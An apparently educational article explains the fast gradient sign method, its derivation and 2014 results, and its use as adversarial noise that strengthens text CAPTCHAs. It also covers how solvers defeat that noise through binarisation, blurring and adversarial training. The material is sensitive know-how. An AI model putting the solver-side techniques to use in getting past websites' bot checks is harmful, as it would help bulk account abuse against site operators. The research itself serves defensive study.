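# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and CAPTCHA Classifiers

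## CAPTCHAs, image classifiers and who perturbs the picture

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. It raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, partly because a fast way to make misleading images would let models train on them. A CAPTCHA is an automated test that should be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites use it to stop programs from registering accounts in bulk or trying thousands of passwords.

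A solver, a program that tries to pass a CAPTCHA automatically, often relies on the kind of image model that FGSM misleads. The operator, the site or service that issues the test, can add FGSM noise to its pictures. The solver's owner can also train it on noisy pictures.

### Text CAPTCHAs and image grids

*A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of the CAPTCHA to the late 1990s, when the search engine AltaVista wanted to keep programs from adding spam addresses to its database. The early tests were text CAPTCHAs, which show a picture of characters for the user to type into a box. Gimpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, showed several English words, bent and overlapping. People found this slow, so EZ-Gimpy showed a single word, and Gimpy-r replaced words with random letters in different fonts.

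As programs got better at reading characters, designers distorted the characters more. This works only while the distortion reduces programs' accuracy more than people's, and by 2014 it no longer did. Xu and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which Google gave people and a program the same set of its most distorted texts. People solved 33% of them, and the program solved 99.8%. FGSM-style noise seemed like a solution because models are sensitive to it and human eyes mostly aren't.

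An image-grid CAPTCHA tests object recognition instead. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 splits a picture into a grid of 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 squares, and the user selects every square that contains, for example, a bus. Many services now also score browser and behaviour signals, which noise in a picture does not affect. According to Google Cloud's *Choose the appropriate key type*, every type of reCAPTCHA key returns a risk score based on how the user interacts with the site. Cloudflare's Turnstile avoids image challenges and relies partly on browser fingerprinting, according to United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI*.

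### From pixels to class probabilities

A program handles a picture as a list of numbers. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image is a list of 784 brightness values, which researchers usually scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so some papers give the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255.

A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each possible class. Logistic regression, about the simplest there is, separates two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

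P(y = 1) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of pixel values, w the list of weights and b the constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. A deep neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions between them. Its last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a network gives scores of 4, 2 and 0 to the classes "B", "8" and "E", the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

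A solver for text CAPTCHAs can classify one character at a time, choosing among perhaps 36 letters and digits. It has to get every character right, so noise can defeat it by making it misread just one. If it has a 90% chance of reading each of five characters correctly, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole string right only 59% of the time. On an image grid, the solver has to decide whether each of nine or sixteen squares contains the object.

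Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For the "B" above, the loss is 0.14, and if noise pushed the probability of "B" down to 0.3, the loss would rise to 1.20. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many labelled pictures.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input holds the weights fixed and gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel got brighter. If the value for one pixel is −2, darkening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, also computes this gradient, so anyone who has the model can get it with little computation. FGSM uses only the sign of each value and moves each pixel one step in that direction.

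The result, if it works, is an adversarial example: an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A "B" that people still read as "B" while the solver answers "8" is one. How slight the alteration must be is a matter of definition, and the FGSM literature mostly uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Writing η for the list of changes, the rule is

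‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is the most that any one pixel may move. With an epsilon of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of brightness 0.5 may end up anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The rule says nothing about how many pixels change. All 784 of them may move by the full 0.1 at once, and FGSM uses that freedom.

The fast gradient sign method assumes that somebody can compute the gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it except, perhaps, the answers it returns. An operator has white-box access with a copy of the solver, including its weights, and black-box access if they see only the strings the solver types. NIST calls the many cases of partial knowledge "gray-box".

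An operator that cannot inspect the target solver usually computes the noise on a surrogate, a model that does the same job and that it can inspect. For example, the operator might train its own character reader on its own CAPTCHAs. The noise transfers when it also works against the target. If it makes the target solver fail on 40 of 100 pictures that the solver would otherwise have read, the noise has transferred in 40% of cases.

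### Noise from the operator, training by the solver's owner

In most research that applies FGSM to CAPTCHAs, the CAPTCHA's operator adds the noise. The operator takes a picture whose answer it knows, computes a perturbation against a model of a solver, and serves the altered picture. The solver should misread it while people still read it correctly. Xu and colleagues note that the noise only has to leave the test usable, and that text CAPTCHAs get stronger noise than photographs because their content is simpler. This is an easier condition than in most work on adversarial examples, where the noise has to be invisible.

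A CAPTCHA operator usually has no access to the solver. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of adversarial noise, points out that this reverses which test is harder. When researchers attack a model to test its defences, white-box access is the severe case, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge ought to withstand a weaker one. For an operator, the black-box test is more demanding, because success against a solver whose weights the operator holds doesn't establish success against one it has never seen. The survey compares sixteen CAPTCHA designs and grades seven as white-box, six as gray-box and three as black-box. It did not find sustained operation in a deployed service for any of them.

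The solver's owner also has the advantage of acting last. The noise in a picture is fixed once the site serves it, and the owner can then filter the picture or retrain the model. In this kind of retraining, called adversarial training, the owner adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the model's training pictures. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective, though it requires heavy computation and usually loses some accuracy on clean pictures.

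Labels may cost more than computation. Xu and colleagues point out that having people label pictures that fool the model is expensive. This applies to noisy pictures that a classifier's owner collects from a site. An owner who adds noise to already labeled pictures can keep the labels, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in their training, but that noise may differ from the site operator's.

Retraining does not always restore a solver's accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe an audio CAPTCHA whose designers added noise to recordings using a repeated form of FGSM and one other method. When they retrained the attacking model on some of these recordings, its accuracy stayed at about 25 to 36%. Still, a result against a solver that never adapts is weak evidence that a design is secure, and only five of the sixteen designs in the survey by Zhang and colleagues were tested against countermeasures aimed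 at the protection.

The usual vocabulary of adversarial examples can be confusing when applied to CAPTCHAs. If a paper reports a 90% "attack success rate" for noise on challenge pictures, the solver now fails on 90 of every 100 pictures, which makes the CAPTCHA stronger. If the solver's owner then retrains it and the rate drops to 10%, a paper on adversarial training would correctly report a more robust model, but the CAPTCHA's operator would have a weaker test. *A blessing in disguise* (2019), which proposes adversarial noise for character CAPTCHAs, avoids the confusion by using "adversarial attack" only for making the distorted pictures and "CAPTCHA crack" only for getting past them. Zhang and colleagues call whoever adds the noise the "protector" and whoever runs the unwanted model the "adversary".

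### Noise from an outsider

"Attack" and "defence" have their ordinary meanings when the site runs the classifier and an outsider perturbs its input. Ordinary text and grid CAPTCHAs give an outsider little chance to do this, because the user sends back typing or clicks rather than a picture. A test that asks for a recording does provide that chance. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Google was testing a challenge in which users make hand gestures in front of a webcam. The software extracts the coordinates of 21 hand knuckles from the video, according to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*. An outsider could, in principle, try to use noise to mislead any system that judges material from the user. Noise that succeeds weakens such a test, and adversarial training by the site strengthens it.

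Studies of D-CAPTCHA, a test for phone calls, provide figures for this situation, though for sound instead of pictures. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) proposed the test in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* as a defence against callers who use a cloned voice. A suspicious caller has to perform a task, such as humming a tune, that a person does easily and a real-time voice model does badly. One classifier then judges whether the response is synthetic, and another whether the caller did the task. *D-CAPTCHA++* (Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the system from its description and attacked it without access to its models' parameters, using a surrogate trained on recordings that the target models had labelled to compute the noise. The attack took repeated sign steps, where FGSM takes one, and clipped the noise to epsilon each time. A second stage then made the noise hard to hear by hiding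 it behind louder sounds. This noise fooled the surrogate 99.76% of the time but the three target detectors only 36 to 42% of the time, which shows how much can be lost in transfer. On recordings of the tasks themselves, the attack succeeded 32.26% of the time against the deepfake detectors and 31.31% against the task classifiers. After adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the sign step and returns the input to the epsilon limit after each one, the rates fell to 2.27% and 0.60%. The detectors' 2.27% comes from training with 40 steps per example; with 20 steps, between 5 and 9% of the noisy recordings still fooled them. Nguyen-Le and colleagues describe no attacker who builds a new surrogate against the retrained models, and they did not send the noisy recordings over a telephone network, where compression might have destroyed some of the noise.

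## The 2014 experiments that introduced the fast gradient sign method

In 2013, making an adversarial example took an optimisation run for every picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong answer l. As a formula, they wanted to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

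where ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Computing the exact answer for a deep network is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead, where the number c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They did this with L-BFGS, an algorithm that takes many gradient-guided steps, and they repeated the run with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the answer l.

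Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every picture and network they tried, with changes that people could hardly see, but it was slow. They hoped to train networks on the altered pictures, which Goodfellow and colleagues judged impractical if it meant running such a slow search during training. FGSM avoids the search by fixing the size of the change in advance and using a single gradient to get a good approximation to the best direction.

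### Deriving the sign step

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on a picture x whose correct answer is y, and g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

This linearises the loss by replacing its curved surface with the flat plane that touches it at x. The first term on the right is fixed, so the linearised loss is largest when the sum is largest.

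The maximum-norm rule lets each ηᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the other pixels do. Each product gᵢηᵢ can therefore reach its maximum independently. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. That gives

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Under the linear approximation, this change raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, the most any permitted change can. A pixel with a tiny gradient changes by as much as a pixel with a large one.

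In practice the method has six steps:

1. Run the picture through the network to get the class probabilities (the forward pass).
2. Compute the loss from the probability of the correct answer.
3. Backpropagate the loss through all the layers to the pixels.
4. Replace each pixel's gradient with its sign: +1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero.
5. Multiply the signs by epsilon and add them to the picture.
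6. Clip any value that has left the valid range, for example by setting 1.1 back to 1.

The original formula does not include clipping, but clipping is an option in CleverHans, a software library of reference attacks that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

The whole procedure takes one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas L-BFGS needs a gradient at every step of every run. But L-BFGS finds smaller changes. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a linear classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. An average change of 0.062 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a similar classifier with an epsilon of 0.25, about four times as much, but they had not tried to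 find the smallest epsilon that would work.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear recogniser is a logistic regression on 784 pixels, with each weight either +0.02 or −0.02. For one picture, the score w·x + b is +2.00, so the recogniser gives the correct class a probability of 0.88.

The loss rises when the score falls, so FGSM darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. With an epsilon of 0.25, changing each pixel lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, which adds up to 3.92 over 784 pixels. The score drops to −1.92, and the probability of the correct class falls to 0.13.

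Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, the pixels' contributions of 0.005 each mostly cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Changing the answer would take a shift more than 14 times as large. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast in real networks. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

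The flat-plane approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.47, but it actually rises by 1.93. FGSM still finds the change that raises the loss most, because this recogniser's loss always rises as the score falls, and no other change within the limit lowers the score as far. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues call FGSM exact for logistic regression. In a deep network, the approximation can also get the direction wrong.

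Clipping can weaken the attack considerably. On a picture of pure black and white, it blocks any change that would make a black pixel darker or a white pixel brighter. If it blocks half of the 784 changes, the score falls by only 1.96, to +0.04, and the recogniser still chooses the right answer, giving it a probability of 0.51.

### Error rates in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on several kinds of model, with full access to each one's gradients.

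| Model | Pictures | Epsilon | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
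| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The shallow softmax classifier is logistic regression extended to ten classes. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds strongly only to pictures close to one of its stored patterns, so its confidence is low on pictures unlike those patterns. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

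The logistic regression result is the easiest to interpret because FGSM is exact for logistic regression. The model, which distinguished 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the altered ones.

An epsilon of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and the change is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it on the grounds that an MNIST pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate a good deal of grey, as human readers do. The same reasoning allows similarly large changes to text CAPTCHAs. The epsilon of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to images preprocessed so that their pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, not to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

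The best-known picture in the paper is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs, misclassified as a gibbon after an FGSM step. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) reproduce it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. The epsilon was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale corresponds to the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image file can store, and the change is invisible. Because the example is a single photograph, it doesn't provide an error rate.

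Two years later, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied FGSM to 50,000 ImageNet photographs and tested Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Even the smallest values of epsilon, starting at 2/255, halved how often the network's first answer was correct. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to 32/255 and sank almost to zero at 128/255, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. Invisible one-step noise fooled this network on many photographs, but far less reliably than visible noise had fooled the digit classifiers.

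All of these attacks were white-box, with one partial exception. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed the noise against only one of the twelve averaged networks, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the pictures. The networks differed only in the random seeds used in training, so this was an easy case of transfer.

### Targeted and repeated steps

The standard method pushes the model away from the correct answer without choosing a wrong one. The targeted form picks a class t and lowers the loss for that class:

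x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

The minus sign lowers the loss for t, which raises the probability of t. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a targeted method because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The same could happen on an image-grid CAPTCHA. If the task is to select every square with a dog, a solver that confuses two breeds still passes. On a text CAPTCHA, any misread character makes the solver fail, so an operator has less reason to choose a target.

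Kurakin and colleagues also repeated the step. Their "basic iterative method", now often called I-FGSM, starts from the original picture and recomputes the gradient after each small move:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. They set α to one brightness level out of 255 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, with ε measured in brightness levels. An ε of 8/255 therefore takes ten steps and ten gradients, while FGSM needs one gradient. I-FGSM produced better adversarial pictures than FGSM for every ε below 48/255. The most effective method they compared was an iterative attack that targeted the class to which the network had given the lowest probability.

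Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the repeated step from many random points around each picture. With δ drawn at random between −ε and +ε for each pixel, the rule is

x⁰ = x + δ

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π, the projection, moves a point outside the permitted box to the nearest point inside it. For the maximum norm this is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping as in I-FGSM, so the two methods differ only in where they start and how often they restart.

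Random starts test whether an attack has got stuck somewhere unrepresentative. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual pictures and found many distinct end points with nearly the same loss. They concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. There is no such evidence for FGSM. Durgule (2026) notes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that researchers later found FGSM to underestimate how vulnerable a model is. Durgule tests networks with 20 PGD steps from each of three random starts and keeps the worst result for each picture, which takes about 60 gradients per picture. Later variants also carry momentum from one step to the next.

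On the linear recogniser in the worked example, I-FGSM would finish exactly where FGSM does, because the weights never change and every step would have the same signs. When repeated steps beat a single step of the same total size, as they did on Inception v3, the signs of the gradient must have changed between steps.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a bigger conclusion from FGSM's success. They argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear models. In a linear model,

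w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

and the sign step changes the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The limit on each pixel does not shrink as n grows, so with enough pixels many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

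Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 4 and varied epsilon along the FGSM direction. The scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of epsilon. The rival idea, from Szegedy and colleagues, was that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered among ordinary inputs. If that were right, pushing the image further in the same direction should soon have moved it out of the pocket. The experiment covered only one image and one network, but broad regions of error would also help to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since noise would only have to point roughly the right way to work on a second model.

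They tested this by showing a shallow softmax classifier and a much less linear RBF network the pictures that had fooled a maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, though they acknowledged that it did not explain every shared mistake.

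#### The number of pixels

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument about pixel numbers. The change in the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself. For a linear recogniser, the smallest epsilon that brings the score to zero is

ε = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In the worked example, the threshold is 2.00 / 15.68, or about 0.13. Enlarging the picture increases the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change.

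They checked this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the digits required changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the change per pixel was almost the same even though the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

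They also built a linear classifier that had no adversarial examples. One class of pictures had a black right half and the other a white right half, with random noise on the left in both. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. The only way to change its answer was to turn the right half from black to white, which would change a person's answer too.

Their own explanation is that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes runs close to the data. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the training pictures hardly vary, it can still separate them perfectly, but a small step in that direction can move a picture across it.

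The number of pixels still explains why random noise is so much weaker than FGSM, because small changes add up when they all push the same way. In the worked example, the directed change is 28 times as large as the typical random one, and 28 is the square root of the number of pixels, 784. For a picture of 200 by 200 pixels with weights of equal size, the ratio would be 200. But the argument does not show that having many pixels is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

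#### Counting the linear pieces

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning its slope is constant within each piece and changes at the borders. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised a way to find every border that a straight line through the input space crosses. They reasoned that if the linear explanation were right, a picture and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece.

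They found many borders between the two, and the FGSM direction usually crossed more of them than a random direction did. In one of their comparisons on normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76.

Crossing many borders would not matter if the gradient hardly changed at each one, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the way to its adversarial version. The average error was above 250%, which rules out the claim that the network is close to linear between the two pictures. They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

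The gradient may still be useful over that distance, because an error in the gradient can come from its length as well as its direction. If a gradient grew to 3.5 times its original length without turning, it would be off by 250%, but all of FGSM's signs would still be right. The maxout network's 89.4% error rate suggests that on MNIST the signs stay useful over a distance of 0.25. The flat stretch in the Inception v3 results, where a larger epsilon brought little extra error, suggests that on photographs they stop being useful over a shorter distance. Mądry and colleagues even found adversarial changes that pointed against the gradient at the original picture, even though a linear approximation would predict that such changes lower the loss.

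#### Fragile features

Neither version of the linear explanation accounts for why a network's weights respond to patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns are "non-robust features", which help predict a photograph's class but which a small change can reverse. On their account, ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these features along with visible ones such as ears and tails.

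Their experiment began with a normally trained network and the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They added slight noise to each picture to make the network assign it to another class, then relabelled the picture with that class. For example, if the noise made the network classify a dog as a cat, the picture was labelled "cat" in the new training set. Most of the new set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested that network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

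With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set and 10% for guessing. A second version of the experiment addressed the objection that the noise might have made the pictures look very slightly like their new classes. Every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would do worse than chance on the test. The network still got 43.7% right, so the noise must have carried real information about the classes.

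This explains transfer better than linearity does, because two networks trained on similar photographs tend to find the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the original network's noise most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A fragile feature may consist of weak contributions from hundreds of pixels, and the sign step could reverse it by changing each pixel slightly. The linear explanation is still right that small coordinated changes add up, and that moving along the gradient at the original picture often keeps increasing the classifier's error far enough to be useful for an attack, but its claim that linearity is the primary cause has not held up.

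Fragile features aren't the whole cause either, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, still called the question open. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%) and then separated two kinds of adversarial example. They attacked one network with 100 PGD steps and tested the successful pictures on four others that differed only in their random seeds. If the four networks' predictions hardly changed, the noise depended on a quirk of the first network, which they call an "adversarial bug".

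On CIFAR-10, by the loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of the successful pictures at an epsilon of 3/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. An operator who works from a surrogate needs noise that exploits something the unknown solver shares, so these results favour the stronger noise that a CAPTCHA can tolerate. But the four test networks had the same design and training data as the attacked network, and a real solver may share neither with the operator's surrogate.

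## Gradient-sign noise on text CAPTCHAs

Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020), in *Robust CAPTCHA Image Generation Enhanced with Adversarial Example Methods*, applied FGSM to text CAPTCHAs. They added noise to CAPTCHA images supplied with Python and measured how often a recogniser could still read them. One FGSM step with an epsilon of 0.15 reduced the recognition rate to 0%. I-FGSM also reached 0%, with 50 steps of 0.1 each. It is unclear from these settings which method changed the images less, because 50 steps of 0.1 could turn a black pixel white unless the total change was limited.

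A third method, DeepFool, still left 45% of the pictures readable after 150 iterations. At each iteration, it estimates how far the picture is from each wrong answer and moves it slightly towards the nearest one. According to Xu and colleagues, DeepFool can fool a model with smaller changes than FGSM needs. For a CAPTCHA, speed matters more than small changes, since a site has to issue many pictures. Xu and colleagues report that FGSM takes under a tenth of a second per picture, while the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, can take more than a hundred seconds.

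The 0% probably comes from a white-box test. In a second paper from the same year, *CAPTCHA Image Generation*, Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020) describe the method as altering test pictures against a trained CAPTCHA recogniser. In *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) criticise the method for requiring access to the solver. If they are right, the result shows that one step along a recogniser's own gradient can make it misread every picture. It does not show whether another solver would fail or whether people could read the pictures.

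Shao and colleagues tested whether FGSM noise computed against one network also fools others. They computed the noise against ResNet50, a deep image network, with an epsilon of 0.1, then tested the noisy characters on ResNet50 and five other networks. ResNet50 recognized none of the characters, but the other networks recognized between 18% and 61%. If errors are independent, a network that recognizes 61% of single characters gets about 14% of four-character strings right. *A Survey on Adversarial Perturbations and Attacks on CAPTCHAs* (Alsuhibany, 2023) reports that the highest success rate designers allow for programs ranges from 0.6% to about 5%. The noise that prevented ResNet50 from recognizing any characters would therefore have left the CAPTCHA too weak against some of the other networks.

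### Keeping the characters readable

Operators already bend and crowd the characters in a text CAPTCHA, so people may find it hard to read even before FGSM noise is added. Azakami, Shibata and colleagues (2019) started from this problem in *Creation of Adversarial Examples with Keeping High Visual Performance*. They wrote that ordinary FGSM cannot completely fool a strongly nonlinear network, such as a convolutional network for image recognition, and proposed a way to apply it to character strings that would fool such a network but keep the text readable to people. These aims conflict because the simplest way to fool more networks is to raise epsilon, which makes the noise more visible. Kwon and colleagues' 0% result suggests that ordinary FGSM can be enough against at least some recognisers when epsilon is large.

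Xu and colleagues describe two other designs that use FGSM. Matsuura and colleagues blur the picture before adding the noise, so a solver that blurs it again to remove the noise risks destroying the characters too. However, people also find these pictures relatively hard to read. Zheng and colleagues first show a clean CAPTCHA and judge the user by speed and accuracy. They show an FGSM picture only if the result is inconclusive, so many users never have to read one.

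*A blessing in disguise* directly compares how noise affects people and software. The researchers added either random Gaussian noise or FGSM noise to pictures of single characters, at eight levels each. Each level added five more rounds of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per round for Gaussian noise and a step size of 0.02 for FGSM. They recruited 77 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read 450 characters each, and ran an optical character recognition (OCR) program on the same kinds of picture.

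People's accuracy fell steadily as the random noise increased, while the program remained accurate. Increasing the FGSM noise made the program fail but affected people less. Random noise may have been harder for people partly because it was larger. Five rounds of it add up to a standard deviation of about 0.22, whereas five FGSM steps can change a pixel by at most 0.10. The random noise is larger until the fifth level, where both come to 0.5.

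### Solvers that clean the picture first

The Beijing researchers restored the OCR program's accuracy by first binarising the images, which turns every pixel brighter than a threshold white and every other pixel black. The program then read the characters about equally well at every level of FGSM noise.

Suppose the ink has a brightness of 0.1, the paper 0.9, and the binarisation threshold is 0.5. After an FGSM step with an epsilon of 0.25, no ink pixel is brighter than 0.35 and no paper pixel is darker than 0.65, so binarisation produces the same image as it would without the noise. The noise changes the result only where it pushes a pixel across the threshold, which is easier on a textured background with many intermediate greys.

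Programs that solve text CAPTCHAs normally clean the image first. Alsuhibany describes early solvers that filtered out the background, cut the picture into characters and recognised each one. Many newer networks do the cutting and recognising together. An operator who computes noise only against the recogniser does not account for the cleaning step.

*A blessing in disguise* deals with this by treating the cleaning as part of the model. The noise then has to mislead the whole chain. For a Gaussian blur this is straightforward, because each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours and backpropagation can pass through an average. Binarisation is harder. A slight change to a pixel normally makes no difference to its output, and at the threshold the output jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction. The researchers replaced the jump with a steep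 but smooth curve:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − τ)/ω))

They set the threshold τ to 0.8 and the width ω to 0.05. This maps a pixel of 0.7 to 0.12 and one of 0.9 to 0.88, which are close to black and white, while keeping a usable slope in between. They used this approximation only when passing the gradient back to the picture.

#### Attacking every character

A solver that reads a whole string also differs from the digit classifiers of 2014 in its output. The solver in *A blessing in disguise* extracts features with a convolutional network and reads them with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence position by position. For a four-character CAPTCHA, it produces 12 tokens, each a character or a blank. A decoding step then merges neighbouring repeats and removes the blanks, so "aa-b--ccc-dd", where dashes are blanks, becomes "abcd". Some token errors therefore don't change the answer. For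 example, if noise turned the last "c" into a blank, the solver would still answer "abcd".

The Beijing researchers therefore attacked all the characters at once. They gave each character in the string a random substitute that did not occur in it, and searched for the altered picture x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · Σᵢ max(0, Zᵢ − Sᵢ)

The distance d is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. Sᵢ is the recogniser's score for the substitute at position i, and Zᵢ is the highest score for anything else there. Once the substitute has the highest score, that position adds nothing more to the sum. λ, set to 20, determines how much misreading matters relative to distortion.

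This attack searches for a small change without using a sign step or a fixed epsilon, so it is closer to Szegedy and colleagues' original method than to FGSM. One misread character would be enough to make the solver fail, but attacking more characters lowered its accuracy further and added more distortion.

The researchers trained a solver on 20,000 CAPTCHAs and tested it on 500 pictures for each combination of difficulty and noise. The solver blurred and binarised each picture before reading it. The researchers also had 164 Mechanical Turk workers read pictures of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of strings read correctly.

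| CAPTCHA | Reader | No noise | Noise that ignores cleaning | Noise that allows for cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Solver | 100% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Easy | People | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Medium | Solver | 91% | 58% | 0% |
| Medium | People | 73% | 67% | 65% |
| Hard | Solver | 81% | 45% | 4% |
| Hard | People | 56% | 51% | 49% |

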